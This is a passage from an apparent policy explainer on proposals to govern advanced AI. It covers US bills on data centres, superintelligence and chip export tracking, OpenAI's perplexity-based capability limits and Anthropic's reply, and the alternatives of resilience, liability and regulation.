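American politicians have proposed several laws that overlap with these plans. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI products safe, protect workers and share the profits. It would cover any site used for large-scale AI, and many other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts, enough power for at least 15,000 H100s.

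The bill would leave existing data centres running and would not limit how they train AI, but it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. American chip designers would have few legal customers left at home or abroad, so the effect on them could resemble a production moratorium. Chinese manufacturers would be free to keep making chips and might take over the foreign market.

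Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. To enforce that ban, officials would need to know what data centres were doing, though it would not restrict chips directly.

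The more modest Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that exported AI chips remain where they are allowed to be. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, suggests using timing signals to locate each chip to within about 50 miles. Companies would keep the data and report only credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

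The bill expressly avoids requiring anything that might hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Action Fund calls this a ban on such features, but the clause it quotes says only that the law does not require them. Even so, the wording shows that American politics was far from accepting the licences and remote switches in several of these plans. Nvidia opposes kill switches, and trade associations argue that location checks are untested and could hurt exports. The Action Fund replies that better tracking would let the United States sell more chips to its allies.

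President Trump had sent mixed signals. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An agreement that bound China equally would meet his condition about China but would still conflict with his opposition to robust regulation.

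China had called for cooperation on AI rather than a halt. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and stressed that developing countries should share in the technology. His proposal fits a monitoring agreement with shared computing power better than a ban. But China's relations with the United States were poor. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation.

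Sanders's data centre bill quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said in 2026 that they would slow down if others did. That condition makes reliable checks more important, because neither would want to stop alone.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would change over time.

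OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Unlike a limit on FLOP, this measure accounts for better training methods.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that companies would use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

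The proposal would neither monitor nor ban chips, so companies would find it easier to accept than either route. But it could not reveal a model that a company kept secret. To rule out secret models, someone would have to check how the company used its chips, which brings back most of the difficulties of monitoring.

### People who reject both routes

Many people who take AI's dangers seriously do not want governments to control chips this tightly. Some accept export controls and identity checks on large customers but think stricter measures carry growing risks of their own, including surveillance and abuse of power.

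Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society fragile when they fail. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences such as cybersecurity and pandemic preparation against whatever harm AI causes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to transform society, but only as quickly as people and organisations can adapt to it.

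Scher and colleagues support such defences but think they would not be enough. An attacker may need only one weapon that is cheap to use and hard to stop, possibly a biological one. Even where defence is possible, it may come too late. An AI that can find software weaknesses might attack many systems before anyone repairs them.

Lawsuits are another alternative. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts make AI developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Companies would then have a reason to avoid disasters too large for them to pay for. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, for AI that is highly capable, general and able to act alone, and would allow criminal charges against executives in the worst cases.

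Liability needs no inspectors in data centres and can use existing courts. But lawsuits come after something has gone wrong. As MIRI points out, a company could make huge profits if superintelligence worked, but nobody could collect damages if it killed everyone. Aguirre himself regards liability as a quick first step and also wants regulation and limits on computing.

Ordinary regulation would let developers continue if they met safety standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring strict oversight of development above a certain amount of computing, including audits of the models, their security and the company's management. This would cost far less than a halt and could adapt as auditors learned more.

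Regulation also assumes that auditors can recognise a safe model. Scher and colleagues reject regulation because they think nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. Supporters can reply that auditors do not need to know how to make AI safe, because they could refuse permission whenever a developer failed to show that its model was safe. Under that rule, it might be years before any developer qualified. Regulation would then become a halt in practice, and governments would again have to stop companies and rival states from training without permission.
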